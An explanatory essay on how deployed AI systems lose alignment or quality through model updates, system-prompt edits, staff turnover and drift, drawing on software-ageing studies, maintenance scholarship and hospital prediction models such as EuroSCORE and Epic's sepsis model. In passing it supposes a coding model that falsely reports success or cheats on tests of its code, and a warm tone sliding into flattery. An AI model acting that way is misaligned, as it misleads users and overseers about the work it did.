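# Keeping deployed AI systems aligned over years of updates, changing use and staff turnover

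## What it takes for a deployed AI system to stay aligned

An AI system is aligned when it behaves as its developers intend and meets a stated standard, including in what it refuses and how honestly it answers. Alignment is distinct from capability, since a very capable system may still mislead its users. Developers do much of their alignment work before release, while they train and test a model. They then keep the system in service for years and keep changing it, so good behaviour at release is only partial evidence of how it will behave two years later.

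People now use the term AI mainly for systems that rely on artificial neural networks, as Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) explains. Developers can change how a chatbot of this kind behaves by altering its weights, its system prompt or its product layer. The weights are the numbers that the network acquires in training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The product layer is the software around the model, such as memory handling, default settings and tools.

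### One assistant from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has kept its name while the models behind it have changed. OpenAI introduced the model GPT-4o in May 2024. In February 2026 it made the tone of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more measured, and three days later it retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.3 Instant followed, with changes made in response to users' complaints. By November, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed two GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the models.

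The product layer changed as well. 9to5Mac reported that in July 2026 OpenAI turned Codex, its application for running coding agents, into the new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) records that in September the company added a tool for analysing a business's connected data and let users reach files in Box, Dropbox and SharePoint. Additions like these also change the model's inputs, because a model that can open a shared folder has to read documents that the user did not write and may never have looked at.

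OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, the standard by which it judges its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, presented a version that aimed to cover every reason for refusing a request and explicitly embraced "intellectual freedom". A model that avoided contested topics might have passed under an older version and failed under this one, even if its weights had not changed.

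Maintainers change too, and this is harder to see from outside. Suppose an engineer adds a sentence to a system prompt to stop the model guessing at drug doses, then leaves the company a year later. A successor who wants a shorter prompt sees no reason for the sentence and deletes it. The edit is reasonable given what the successor knows, but the model may start guessing again.

The vocabulary for such events comes partly from software engineering and partly from machine learning. The examples in the table are invented.

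| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training that changes the weights of an already trained model | A firm trains a chatbot on its own support transcripts |
| Patch | A targeted change to correct one fault in a system already in use, whether in weights, system prompt, filters or product layer | An engineer adds a prompt line against invented citations |
| Regression | A loss of previously good behaviour that results from a change | After that patch, the model stops giving real citations too |
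| Input drift | A change over time in what a system receives to work on | Users who once asked for recipes start pasting in contracts |
| Concept drift | A change over time in what the right output is for the same input | A new guideline makes last year's correct dose wrong |
| Rollback | Returning a system to an earlier version | The firm restores last week's weights |
| Staged release | Giving a change to a small share of users first and widening it if no harm appears | One user in a hundred gets the update for two days |
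| Black-box evaluation | Testing a model only by its outputs to chosen inputs | A tester sends 500 harmful requests and counts the refusals |
| Post-update alignment | Alignment that persists after the weights change | The refusal count holds after fine-tuning on tax law |
| Maintenance | Work that keeps a system in its intended state, often before anything breaks | Staff repeat the same refusal test every week |
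| Transformative repair | Repair that changes the system or the organisation around it, where maintenance would restore the earlier state | After a bad update, the firm gives a safety team a veto over releases |

Real events fit these terms loosely. The Model Spec revision amounts to concept drift, though OpenAI made the change deliberately. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI also began its GPT-6 release with members of a programme for cyber-security work. This resembles a staged release, but security specialists are not typical users, so finding few problems among them would be weak evidence about what will happen when the general public uses the model.

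### Losing quality and losing alignment

Users who complain that an assistant has "got worse" may be describing a loss of quality, such as code that no longer runs or summaries that miss the main point. They may also be describing a loss of alignment, where the assistant now refuses harmless requests, helps with harmful ones, or agrees with a user's mistake. A coding model that fails a task and reports the failure has a quality problem, but if it reports success instead, it also has an alignment problem, however small the task.

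Style and alignment overlap in places. OpenAI described its February 2026 adjustment as an improvement in "style and quality", but its Model Spec includes guidance on default conversational style, so by the company's own standard, tone is partly a matter of alignment. That seems right, because a warm tone can become flattery, and flattery can be dishonest.

A loss of quality is only indirect evidence about alignment, and its strength depends on the cause. If an overloaded server slows every answer down, that is almost no evidence about the model's honesty. If a change to the weights damaged the model's arithmetic, it could also have affected its refusals, and someone should check. A loss of quality can also expose weak monitoring. If a company takes weeks to notice that an update broke ordinary tasks, its checks missed something fairly easy to measure and would probably have missed a subtler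 change in candour. Better performance, however, doesn't show that a model is still aligned, because a model can become better at programming and more willing to cheat on tests of its code at the same time.

### Maintenance and repair

Somebody has to decide whether a system has got worse, and people disagree about it. According to an article from Colgate University, the sociologist Christopher Henke followed maintenance workers around a university campus and encountered what he calls the cold-office problem. An office worker reports that the heating has failed, the mechanic finds the controls in order, and the worker is still cold. The repair then consists largely of conversation and negotiation. A user who finds a chatbot evasive and an engineer whose dashboard shows a normal refusal rate are in much the same position.

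Henke and Benjamin Sims later defined repair as "restoring both social and material order", and divided it into repair as maintenance and repair as transformation. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, applies this distinction to software that makes or supports decisions. Maintenance protects the existing arrangement through routine upkeep or emergency fixes, while transformation changes it. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala warn that the new arrangement may serve the already powerful as easily as anyone else. An AI company that has shipped a harmful update can maintain the existing arrangement by restoring the old version, or transform it by changing who approves updates. It can also do neither and mask the symptom, as a public broadcaster's staff did when their recommender system, which suggests content to an audience, went wrong.

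Henke and Sims's bridge example is especially relevant to patches. In 1995 state engineers wanted to put steel jackets on the columns of the San Diego–Coronado Bridge to protect it against earthquakes. The jackets would have covered the murals of Chicano Park, which artists had painted on the columns after the bridge cut through a Mexican-American neighbourhood. The engineers had assumed the job was purely technical, and needed other people to tell them what else the columns were used for. They eventually found a design that spared most of the murals.

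Jackson (2014), in *Rethinking Repair*, proposes a more general change of starting point, which he calls broken world thinking. He starts from erosion, breakdown and decay and asks what work keeps things going in spite of them, whereas scholars of technology usually start from invention and treat breakdown as an interruption. For a deployed model, this means asking what people were doing during the thirteen months when it didn't fail, instead of why it failed in the fourteenth. Jackson also suggests that people who fix a technology may know things about it that neither its designers nor its users do. He does not particularly favor keeping things as they are, and he describes the early Internet as growing because people hit the limits of its protocols and worked around them. His view tends to erase the line between restoring a system and redesigning it, which is a drawback for anyone judging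 AI updates. Henke and Sims's distinction is more useful there, because a company that says it has "fixed" a model may have done either.

In an interview (Hiott, *The Care of Things*), Jérôme Denis and David Pontille say they came to study maintenance by accident. They had studied the signs of the Paris metro and concluded that the signs worked because they were standardised, sturdy and unchanging. Near the end of the project, a contact mentioned the maintenance department. They spent a day with its workers and found that the signs were fragile and often out of date. In *Beyond breakdown*, Denis and Pontille (2017) conclude more generally that where specialists do the upkeep, maintenance succeeds when users notice nothing. The workers deal with faults routinely, while everyone else rarely sees them and is alarmed by them. *Before Breakdown, After Repair* (Denis and Pontille, 2023) therefore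 distinguishes maintenance from repair, which responds to a breakdown that has already happened.

They contrast the metro signs with the Zimbabwe Bush Pump, a water pump designed so that almost anyone can adjust it. Its users expect it to change and treat breakdowns as temporary. A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers resembles the metro signs, while a model whose weights anyone can download is closer to the pump. It is therefore harder to say which altered copies of the downloadable model are still "the same" model, or who should be responsible for them.

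If good maintenance goes unnoticed, the public record of AI systems will lean towards failures. Companies write long explanations of updates that went wrong but have little reason to describe the ones a tester stopped. Case studies can therefore show how alignment fails, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it fails. *Maintenance and Its Knowledges* (Denis, Florentin and Pontille, 2023) adds that upkeep generates knowledge, much of it tied to particular situations and to the people who handle the object being maintained. A manual captures some of that knowledge, but the rest can be lost when the people who have it leave.

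Anna and Kelly Pendergrast applied these ideas to AI in their 2021 essay *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*. They argue that debates on AI ethics concentrate on design, near-term effects and correction after catastrophe, and neglect upkeep, which they call "under-researched and under-resourced". They count both the low-paid workers who label and clean data and the officials who decide where to use a system as maintainers, and they think maintenance may include shutting a system down. The essay gives examples but doesn't survey research, and it predates ChatGPT. Changelogs and published standards have since addressed part of the complaint, but a changelog lists changes, and the Pendergrasts are mostly concerned with the monitoring and small corrections between them.

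### Software ageing and the limits of the comparison

Software engineers faced the problem of upkeep decades before AI companies did. Parnas (1994) argues in *Software Aging* that programs age for two reasons, even though a program is a mathematical object and mathematics does not decay.

Parnas calls the first "lack of movement", in which the world changes and the owners leave the program alone. His own first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want it. GPT-4o may be an AI parallel. OpenAI kept it available through the API when it removed the model from ChatGPT, so a business could keep using the same model while its customers' questions, the facts and the Model Spec changed. This is worse than Parnas's case, where the old program would still give correct results. An unchanged model can give answers that have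 become false, in the same assured tone as before, because its training data are a snapshot of the world at one time, as the Pendergrasts say of neglected databases.

The second cause is "ignorant surgery", which means changing a program without knowing the concept behind its design. That concept is usually simple, and anyone who knows it can find the parts that a change must touch. People who don't know it make changes that contradict it, and maintainers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After enough such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. Maintainers who feel short of time make this worse by skipping the documentation. Deleting the sentence about drug doses is ignorant surgery on a system prompt, and a team that fine-tunes a model without knowing why its predecessors trained it to hedge may do the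 same to the weights.

The two causes pull against each other. Owners who freeze a system let it fall behind, and owners who update it risk damaging it. Parnas thinks ageing inevitable in any successful product, but he does offer ways to slow it:

- Designers should estimate which kinds of change are likely and confine each to a small part of the code, a principle known as information hiding.
- They should write down design decisions as they make them.
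- Someone responsible for the product's long-term future should review every design, with the power to veto changes that save time now at a great cost later.

Documentation can help even when it is written late. Parnas once asked an undergraduate to document a program that had stopped working and whose author had left the country. The student wasn't asked to look for bugs, but had to read every routine closely to document it. The student suggested some changes and got the program running again.

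All of this applies fairly well to the product layer and the system prompt, which are code and text, so an engineer can write the reason for each prompt instruction next to it. It applies poorly to the weights. The student could recover the design by reading the program, but a neural network has no readable design. Its developers chose the training data and method, and losing the people who remember those choices does real harm, but nobody wrote the rule by which the model declines a request. Researchers can trace some of a network's internal mechanisms, but they are far from having a specification to check an edit against. In Parnas's terms, even the original team performs partly ignorant surgery when it edits the weights.

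The other weakness concerns how far a change spreads. Let $f(x, w)$ be some score of the model's behaviour on an input $x$ with weights $w$, such as its tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount $d$, which the training procedure chooses to improve answers on the training examples. On some other input $x'$ the score then shifts by roughly

$$\nabla_w f(x', w) \cdot d$$

The estimated shift in the score for $x'$ is the sum, over all weights, of how far each weight moved times the score's sensitivity to that weight. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so the sum is zero only if the contributions cancel or the weights that moved do not matter for $x'$. Ordinary fine-tuning guarantees neither. Developers can mix examples of the old behaviour into the training, which protects the cases they thought of and perhaps similar ones. The shift elsewhere may well be negligible,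 but they have to measure it to find out.

A careless edit to an ordinary program, like an update to a model's weights, can break something seemingly unrelated. But a programmer can trace which parts of the program depend on the changed line, and information hiding keeps their number small. For weights, the practical substitute for this tracing is black-box evaluation, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs users will send.

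A model's weights are simple to roll back. A company that has kept the old file can restore the model exactly, without having to understand what went wrong. But this brings back the problem of a model that stays the same while its use changes.

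## What records of long-lived software show about ageing and faulty fixes

Parnas based his account of ageing on long experience and on reasoning about how people change programs. Testing it requires many years of data on what people changed in a program and what went wrong afterwards. Several research groups have studied such data, and their results don't all agree.

### Code decay in a telephone switch

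*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) examines more than fifteen years of changes to a telephone switching system's software. The whole system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The statistics come from one subsystem of about 100 modules (directories of related files) and 2,500 files, to which about 500 people had made about 130,000 edits.

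Eick and colleagues call code decayed when it is harder to change than it should be, in cost, time or the quality of the result. A program can therefore work correctly and still be decayed. It can even gain value as it decays, because changes that add features may also make later changes harder. Nobody knows exactly how hard a change "should" be, so Eick and colleagues looked for symptoms of decay.

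One symptom of ageing is that a single change more often affects several files. In well-organised code, an engineer can make most changes within one file. The chance that a change touched more than one file rose from below 2% in 1989 to above 5% in 1996. The modules also became less independent. In 1988 they formed two clusters, and engineers who changed a module in one cluster seldom had to touch the other. The clusters had mostly merged by the end of 1989 and were no longer visible by 1996. New requirements can cause these problems even in a sound design. The designers of switching systems, for example, had assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, which stopped being true when mobile phones arrived.

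The decay was fairly mild, though. Even in 1996 the great majority of changes stayed within one file, and some of the increase may reflect the subsystem's growth. Eick and colleagues found no "dramatic, widespread decay" and acknowledge that engineers could still add features to the product after fifteen years.

Their results on faults are more useful for anyone who maintains an AI system. They come from a companion study, Graves, Karr and colleagues (1998), *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*. The best model scores the fault potential of a module $m$ from its past changes:

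$$F(m) \propto \sum_{c} e^{-0.75\,a_c}\,\log(n_c)$$

Here $a_c$ is the age of change $c$ in years and $n_c$ is the number of lines it added or deleted in the module. Large, recent changes count most, and a change loses half its weight in about eleven months. Once the model included the changes, adding the module's length or complexity did not improve its predictions. Adding the number of developers who had worked on the module did not improve them either, perhaps because the organisation enforced strict programming standards.

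Graves and colleagues also found that a module a year older than an otherwise similar one had roughly a third fewer faults. This is more consistent with Parnas's "ignorant surgery" than with the idea that code wears out with time. But it is a correlation, and engineers may leave a module alone because it already works.

### How often a fix is faulty

Fixing a bug also means changing the program. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over twelve years. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. They give these as minimum figures, which makes sense because unnoticed faulty fixes can't be counted. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the share was 39%.

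Almost half of these mistakes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post on the study. The post also quotes a lower estimate from the software researcher Capers Jones, who put the share of bad repairs at roughly 7% overall and above 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. Jones counted all repairs, whereas Yin and colleagues looked only at operating-system bugs that had escaped testing, and such bugs are probably harder to fix.

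Yin and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never before touched the files involved. This is suggestive, but if such newcomers also wrote 27% of the correct fixes, their inexperience would not explain the errors. The blog post adds time pressure and narrow focus as causes. Developers concentrate on the bug in front of them and may not look for other places that need the same fix, while testers check that the reported fault has gone and look little further. A company makes the same mistake if it patches a chatbot and then tests only the prompts that users complained about.

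Each faulty fix needs another fix, so if a share $p$ of fixes fail independently, engineers need on average $1/(1-p)$ attempts per bug. That is 1.17 attempts at the lower of Yin and colleagues' rates and 1.32 at the higher. Those averages seem tolerable, but failures probably cluster in the code that people understand least. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* covers sequences in which fixing one regression causes another, and fixing that one causes a third. It draws on 1,579 regression bugs and 2,630 commits (recorded code changes) from 57 versions of Linux.

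Since 2013, Linux developers have logged which commit introduced a mistake alongside the commit that fixed it, making this research possible. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) describes a dataset of 90,760 such fixes. An AI company could keep a similar log for its system prompt and product layer. For a fault in the weights, it could often identify only the training run after which the fault appeared, and a run may involve thousands of examples.

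### OpenBSD and the case for improvement

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether its vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit, became rarer as the system aged. They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, and followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years. For each of the 140 vulnerabilities discovered in that time, they searched older source code by hand to find when it first appeared.

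The starting version, 2.3, already contained 87 of the vulnerabilities. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 (95% confidence interval 43 to 73) in the first half of the period to 28 (18 to 38) in the second, and the intervals do not overlap. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged from version 2.3. Improvement was slow, since half of the old vulnerabilities took more than two and a half years to be reported.

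This contradicted Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), which could not rule out that people keep finding holes in a given program at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter had more precise dates and deliberately chose a system whose developers hunt for vulnerabilities. Their result therefore shows that software can improve with age, but it is weak evidence about software whose owners don't make that effort.

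Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, for a total of 263 vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in almost every release, but in newly written code it fluctuated without a clear trend. OpenBSD seems to have become safer because people kept repairing existing code. Shi and colleagues found no reliable sign that its developers had learned to write safer code.

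These counts depend on how hard people search. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure this, so some of the decline might reflect people losing interest in old code. Clark, Frei and colleagues analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) and concluded that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

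In 2026 AI made searching for flaws much cheaper. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had found and exploited 948 distinct flaws at roughly $1,280 each. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process* (Bluhm, 2026) describes what is apparently the same bug as 24 years old. At either age, the bug was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter did their count. In October, *Big Fish* (Paganini, 2026) described an attack that relied on a 37-year-old bug, which is older than OpenBSD itself.

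These discoveries are consistent with the 2006 study, in which Ozment and Schechter estimated from a statistical model that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period. That implies about 129 in total, with some 42 still hidden in late 2005. The discoveries also show how long a fault can survive in code that careful people have read many times. If users report fewer and fewer ways around a chatbot's refusals, the refusals may have become more robust, or the users may have stopped trying.

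### Why one program improves while another decays

Eick and colleagues measured how hard a program was to change, while Ozment and Schechter measured how often people found old faults in one. A program could be hard to change even if people rarely found old faults in it. The two studies' findings about where faults come from are also consistent, since Eick and colleagues found relatively few faults in code that had survived for a long time.

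A little bookkeeping makes the connection clearer. Suppose that in one year new code brings $A$ faults into a program, and engineers attempt $R$ fixes, of which a share $p$ go wrong. If a failed fix leaves one fault where there was one before, the number of faults $N$ changes by

$$\Delta N = A - (1-p)R$$

With $p = 0.2$, a hundred fixes remove a net eighty faults, so the program improves only if new code adds fewer than eighty. In OpenBSD's core, $A$ was small because most of the code stayed unchanged, so even slow repair reduced the number of faults. In the telephone switch, new features kept arriving and increasingly cut across the boundaries between modules. An owner who wants a program to improve can reduce $A$ by leaving the core alone, reduce $p$ by giving fixes to people who know the code, or increase $R$ by looking for faults before users find them.

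Bluhm, who works on OpenBSD's patches, lists bug-free patches and quick reaction among the project's "opposing goals". Developers first commit a fix to the current development version, then adapt it for the stable releases without changing the interfaces that other programs rely on. When a flaw also affects other vendors, they may have to keep the fix secret for up to half a year. Secrecy protects users from attackers but rules out open review and community testing, which might catch a faulty fix.

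Fine-tuning can shift a language model's behaviour well beyond the training examples, so the model probably has no stable core. Even if it has correctly refused a certain request for two years, it has no old, untouched lines of code that preserve this refusal through the next update. The developers' test suite is a better candidate for a stable core. Developers can add a test for each fault they find and keep it when they replace the model, so the suite can improve with age, as OpenBSD did, provided that somebody keeps it current.

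The best-known general theory of how software ages is older than all three studies. From the 1970s, Meir Lehman, at first with Laszlo Belady, studied the growth of large programs, beginning with IBM's operating system OS/360. Eick and colleagues note that Belady and Lehman reported that it was nearly impossible to add code to an aged system without introducing faults. Lehman later formulated eight laws of software evolution for programs that people use in the real world. According to the most important laws, such a program must keep changing or become less satisfactory, its complexity increases unless someone works to reduce it, and its quality appears to decline unless someone rigorously adapts it to its surroundings. Other laws concern steady growth and how feedback regulates the pace of development.

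Early evidence for the laws was thin because it came from a small number of mostly commercial systems. Godfrey and Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, found that Linux had been growing at an increasing rate for years, although Lehman's work suggested that growing complexity should slow a system down. The laws are also hard to test because they predict that a program will get worse unless somebody works to prevent it. Decline therefore counts as confirmation, while improvement, as in OpenBSD, shows only that somebody did the work. The laws are reasonable advice about where effort has to go, but they don't predict how much is enough.

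### Errors that build up in a running program

Engineers also use "software ageing" for a different problem. A program can get worse while it runs, even if nobody changes its code, because small errors accumulate in its memory or it fails to release resources it no longer needs. Restarting the program clears the errors and frees the resources.

The most notorious example is the American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On 25 February 1991 it failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (1992), in *Patriot Missile Defense*, traced the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer cut the number off after 23 binary places, which made it too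 small by

$$0.8 \times 2^{-23} \approx 0.000000095$$

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the calculated time was off by $3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34$ seconds. The radar used the time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next and looked only in a window around that point, called the range gate. The GAO calculated how far the window would move:

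| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours the target would be outside the window. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

A faulty fix was part of the problem. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explained that programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the code but missed others. The prediction depends on the difference between two times, and the system ended up subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If both times had contained the same error, it would have largely cancelled out. The blog post on Yin and colleagues' study warns about this kind of oversight.

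The system's use had also changed. The Army expected crews to move a Patriot often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users reported that accuracy suffered after eight hours. While it wrote a correction, the Army warned crews against "very long" run times. A restart would have taken about a minute, but the Army didn't specify how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

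Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed planned restarts as a general remedy in *Software Rejuvenation*. In their model, a program starts out healthy, after a while enters a state in which failure is likely, and eventually crashes unless somebody restarts it first. A simplified version shows when this pays. Let the program stay healthy for an average time $h$ and then take a further time $d$ to crash. If a restart costs $c_r$ and a crash costs $c_f$, restarting as soon as the program leaves the healthy state is cheaper when

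$$\frac{c_r}{h} < \frac{c_f}{h+d}$$

If a program stays healthy for seven days and would crash three days later, a restart is worthwhile if it costs less than 70% as much as a crash. It usually costs far less, because engineers can schedule it for a quiet hour. AT&T used scheduled restarts in software that collected telephone billing data.

Restarting the Patriot cleared its clock error, but a restart may not help an AI agent with lasting memory. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so errors build up instead in the current conversation and in the notes that the product layer saves and gives back to the model in later sessions. Starting a new conversation doesn't clear the notes. Suppose an agent wrongly records in March that its user has approved automatic payments, and in April writes several more notes that assume this approval. After a restart, the agent reads all of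 them again.

The real equivalent of rejuvenation would be returning an agent's memory to a clean state. A maintainer could erase the memory, but the user would lose its benefits. Restoring an earlier copy preserves more, but someone has to work out when the trouble began. The notes could also be rebuilt from the original conversations, though the model may misread the same conversation again. Each option has greater drawbacks than restarting a billing program, and the benefit is harder to see because an agent with false information about its user in memory keeps working instead of crashing. Recording the date and source of every note would probably help a maintainer find and delete the notes based on a bad one.

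### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers call shortcuts that save work now but create more work later technical debt. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning makes this debt easier to accumulate and harder to notice. They summed up one reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

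Their example is a model that predicts from many input signals. During training, the model learns how much weight to give each signal in the presence of all the others. If engineers add a signal, remove one, or change how one behaves, retraining can alter the weight of every other signal. In the telephone switch, the worrying development was that just over one change in twenty had begun to touch a second file, but a trained model has no equivalent of a change that stays in one file.

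Sculley and colleagues described two further problems that still apply. The first, the correction cascade, starts when a team has a model that almost does what a new task requires. The team trains a second model to correct the first one's mistakes, and perhaps a third to correct the second's. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the later models still correct mistakes that it no longer makes. A company runs the same risk if it tunes an output filter to one chatbot's typical failures and then replaces the chatbot. The second problem is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses the model's output without the model owners' knowledge. The owners may break that program with a change that looks to them like an improvement.

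Their models were mostly much simpler than today's language models, and the slogan is an exaggeration, because many changes have negligible effects elsewhere. But entanglement now extends to the system prompt. Engineers can't confine the effect of an instruction, even if they have documented every one, because the model processes them all together. A new instruction to give shorter answers may also cause the model to leave out a warning that an older instruction was meant to produce.

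## Changing inputs: hospital prediction models over years of use

The histories of the telephone switch and OpenBSD mostly cover changes people made to a program. Parnas's other cause of ageing, where the world changes and the program doesn't, is easier to study in hospitals. Doctors and managers there use statistical models, many built with machine learning, to estimate a patient's risk of dying, suffering kidney damage or needing a bed. These models often stay the same for years, and the hospital finds out what happened to each patient, so researchers can check old predictions against outcomes.

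Hospitals experience both input drift, such as when they start admitting older patients, and concept drift, such as when safer surgery or a new definition of a disease changes the right prediction for the same patient.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the c-statistic, also called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event, such as death, scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give a c-statistic of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives a thousand patients a 10% risk, about a hundred of them should have the event.

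A model can keep its discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk) but lose its calibration (how closely its predicted risks match the real ones). Suppose an initially well-calibrated model sorts 1,000 patients a year into three risk groups. Over five years, better care halves the real risk in every group, and nobody changes the model. It still ranks the groups correctly, but it now predicts twice the real risk for each.

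| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Events in year 1 | Events in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 2% | 14 | 7 |
| Medium | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 | 15 |

The c-statistic falls only from 0.79 to 0.78, because the high group is still the riskiest and the low group the safest. But the model still predicts 64 events, and only 32 happen. If doctors give a drug with serious side effects to anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, they now give it to 200 people in the medium group whose real risk is 5%.

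Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. Its c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

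Both kinds of drift seem to have contributed. The patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so the model predicted more deaths. But deaths fell, which suggests that patients with the same risk factors were less likely to die than before. Surgeons may have been more willing to operate on frail patients because care had improved. The predicted death rate went from about 1.4 times the real rate to 2.7 times, and anyone who checked only the c-statistic would have missed the change.

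### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared how different types of model age. They built seven models to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, all from the 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They then tested the models, unchanged, on the admissions of the next nine years.

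All the models maintained their discrimination, with c-statistics around 0.75, but all came to overpredict risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models, which combine risk factors with fixed coefficients. It stayed small and stable in the random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and the neural network, and these two models also remained calibrated for more of the admissions.

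The main cause was a fall in the rate of kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the old rate would have overstated the risk by about a quarter by the end. Patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would tend to push predictions up further. The differences between the models had another cause, and widened when the associations between individual risk factors and kidney injury changed.

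Regression models do not always drift more than machine learning models. The thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also examined models of death within 30 days of admission, and one type of regression drifted about as little as the random forest. This type penalises large coefficients during fitting, which probably helps because a change in one risk factor then changes the prediction less. Davis still concluded that regressions generally need more frequent checks and updates.

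### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. The model triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. By the study's counts, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts seldom gave doctors information they needed.

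Drift is an unlikely explanation, because the test began in the year the model was released. The definition of sepsis is a better one. In a University of Michigan announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A model trained that way learns to predict which patients the hospital will bill for sepsis, and when. Because the disagreement was about how to define sepsis, monitoring the model against billing codes would not have exposed it. Michigan's result was not an outlier, since *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the original model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

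Then COVID-19 abruptly changed the inputs. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of the rise came from a 35% fall in the number of patients, as hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the daily number of alerts.

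Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many of the patients were very ill, so the model may have correctly identified patients in danger. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported receiving too many.

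Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method (gradient-boosted trees), a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and training on each hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The hospitals kept computing the old model's scores in the background without showing them to staff, which allowed a comparison on the same patients:

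| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
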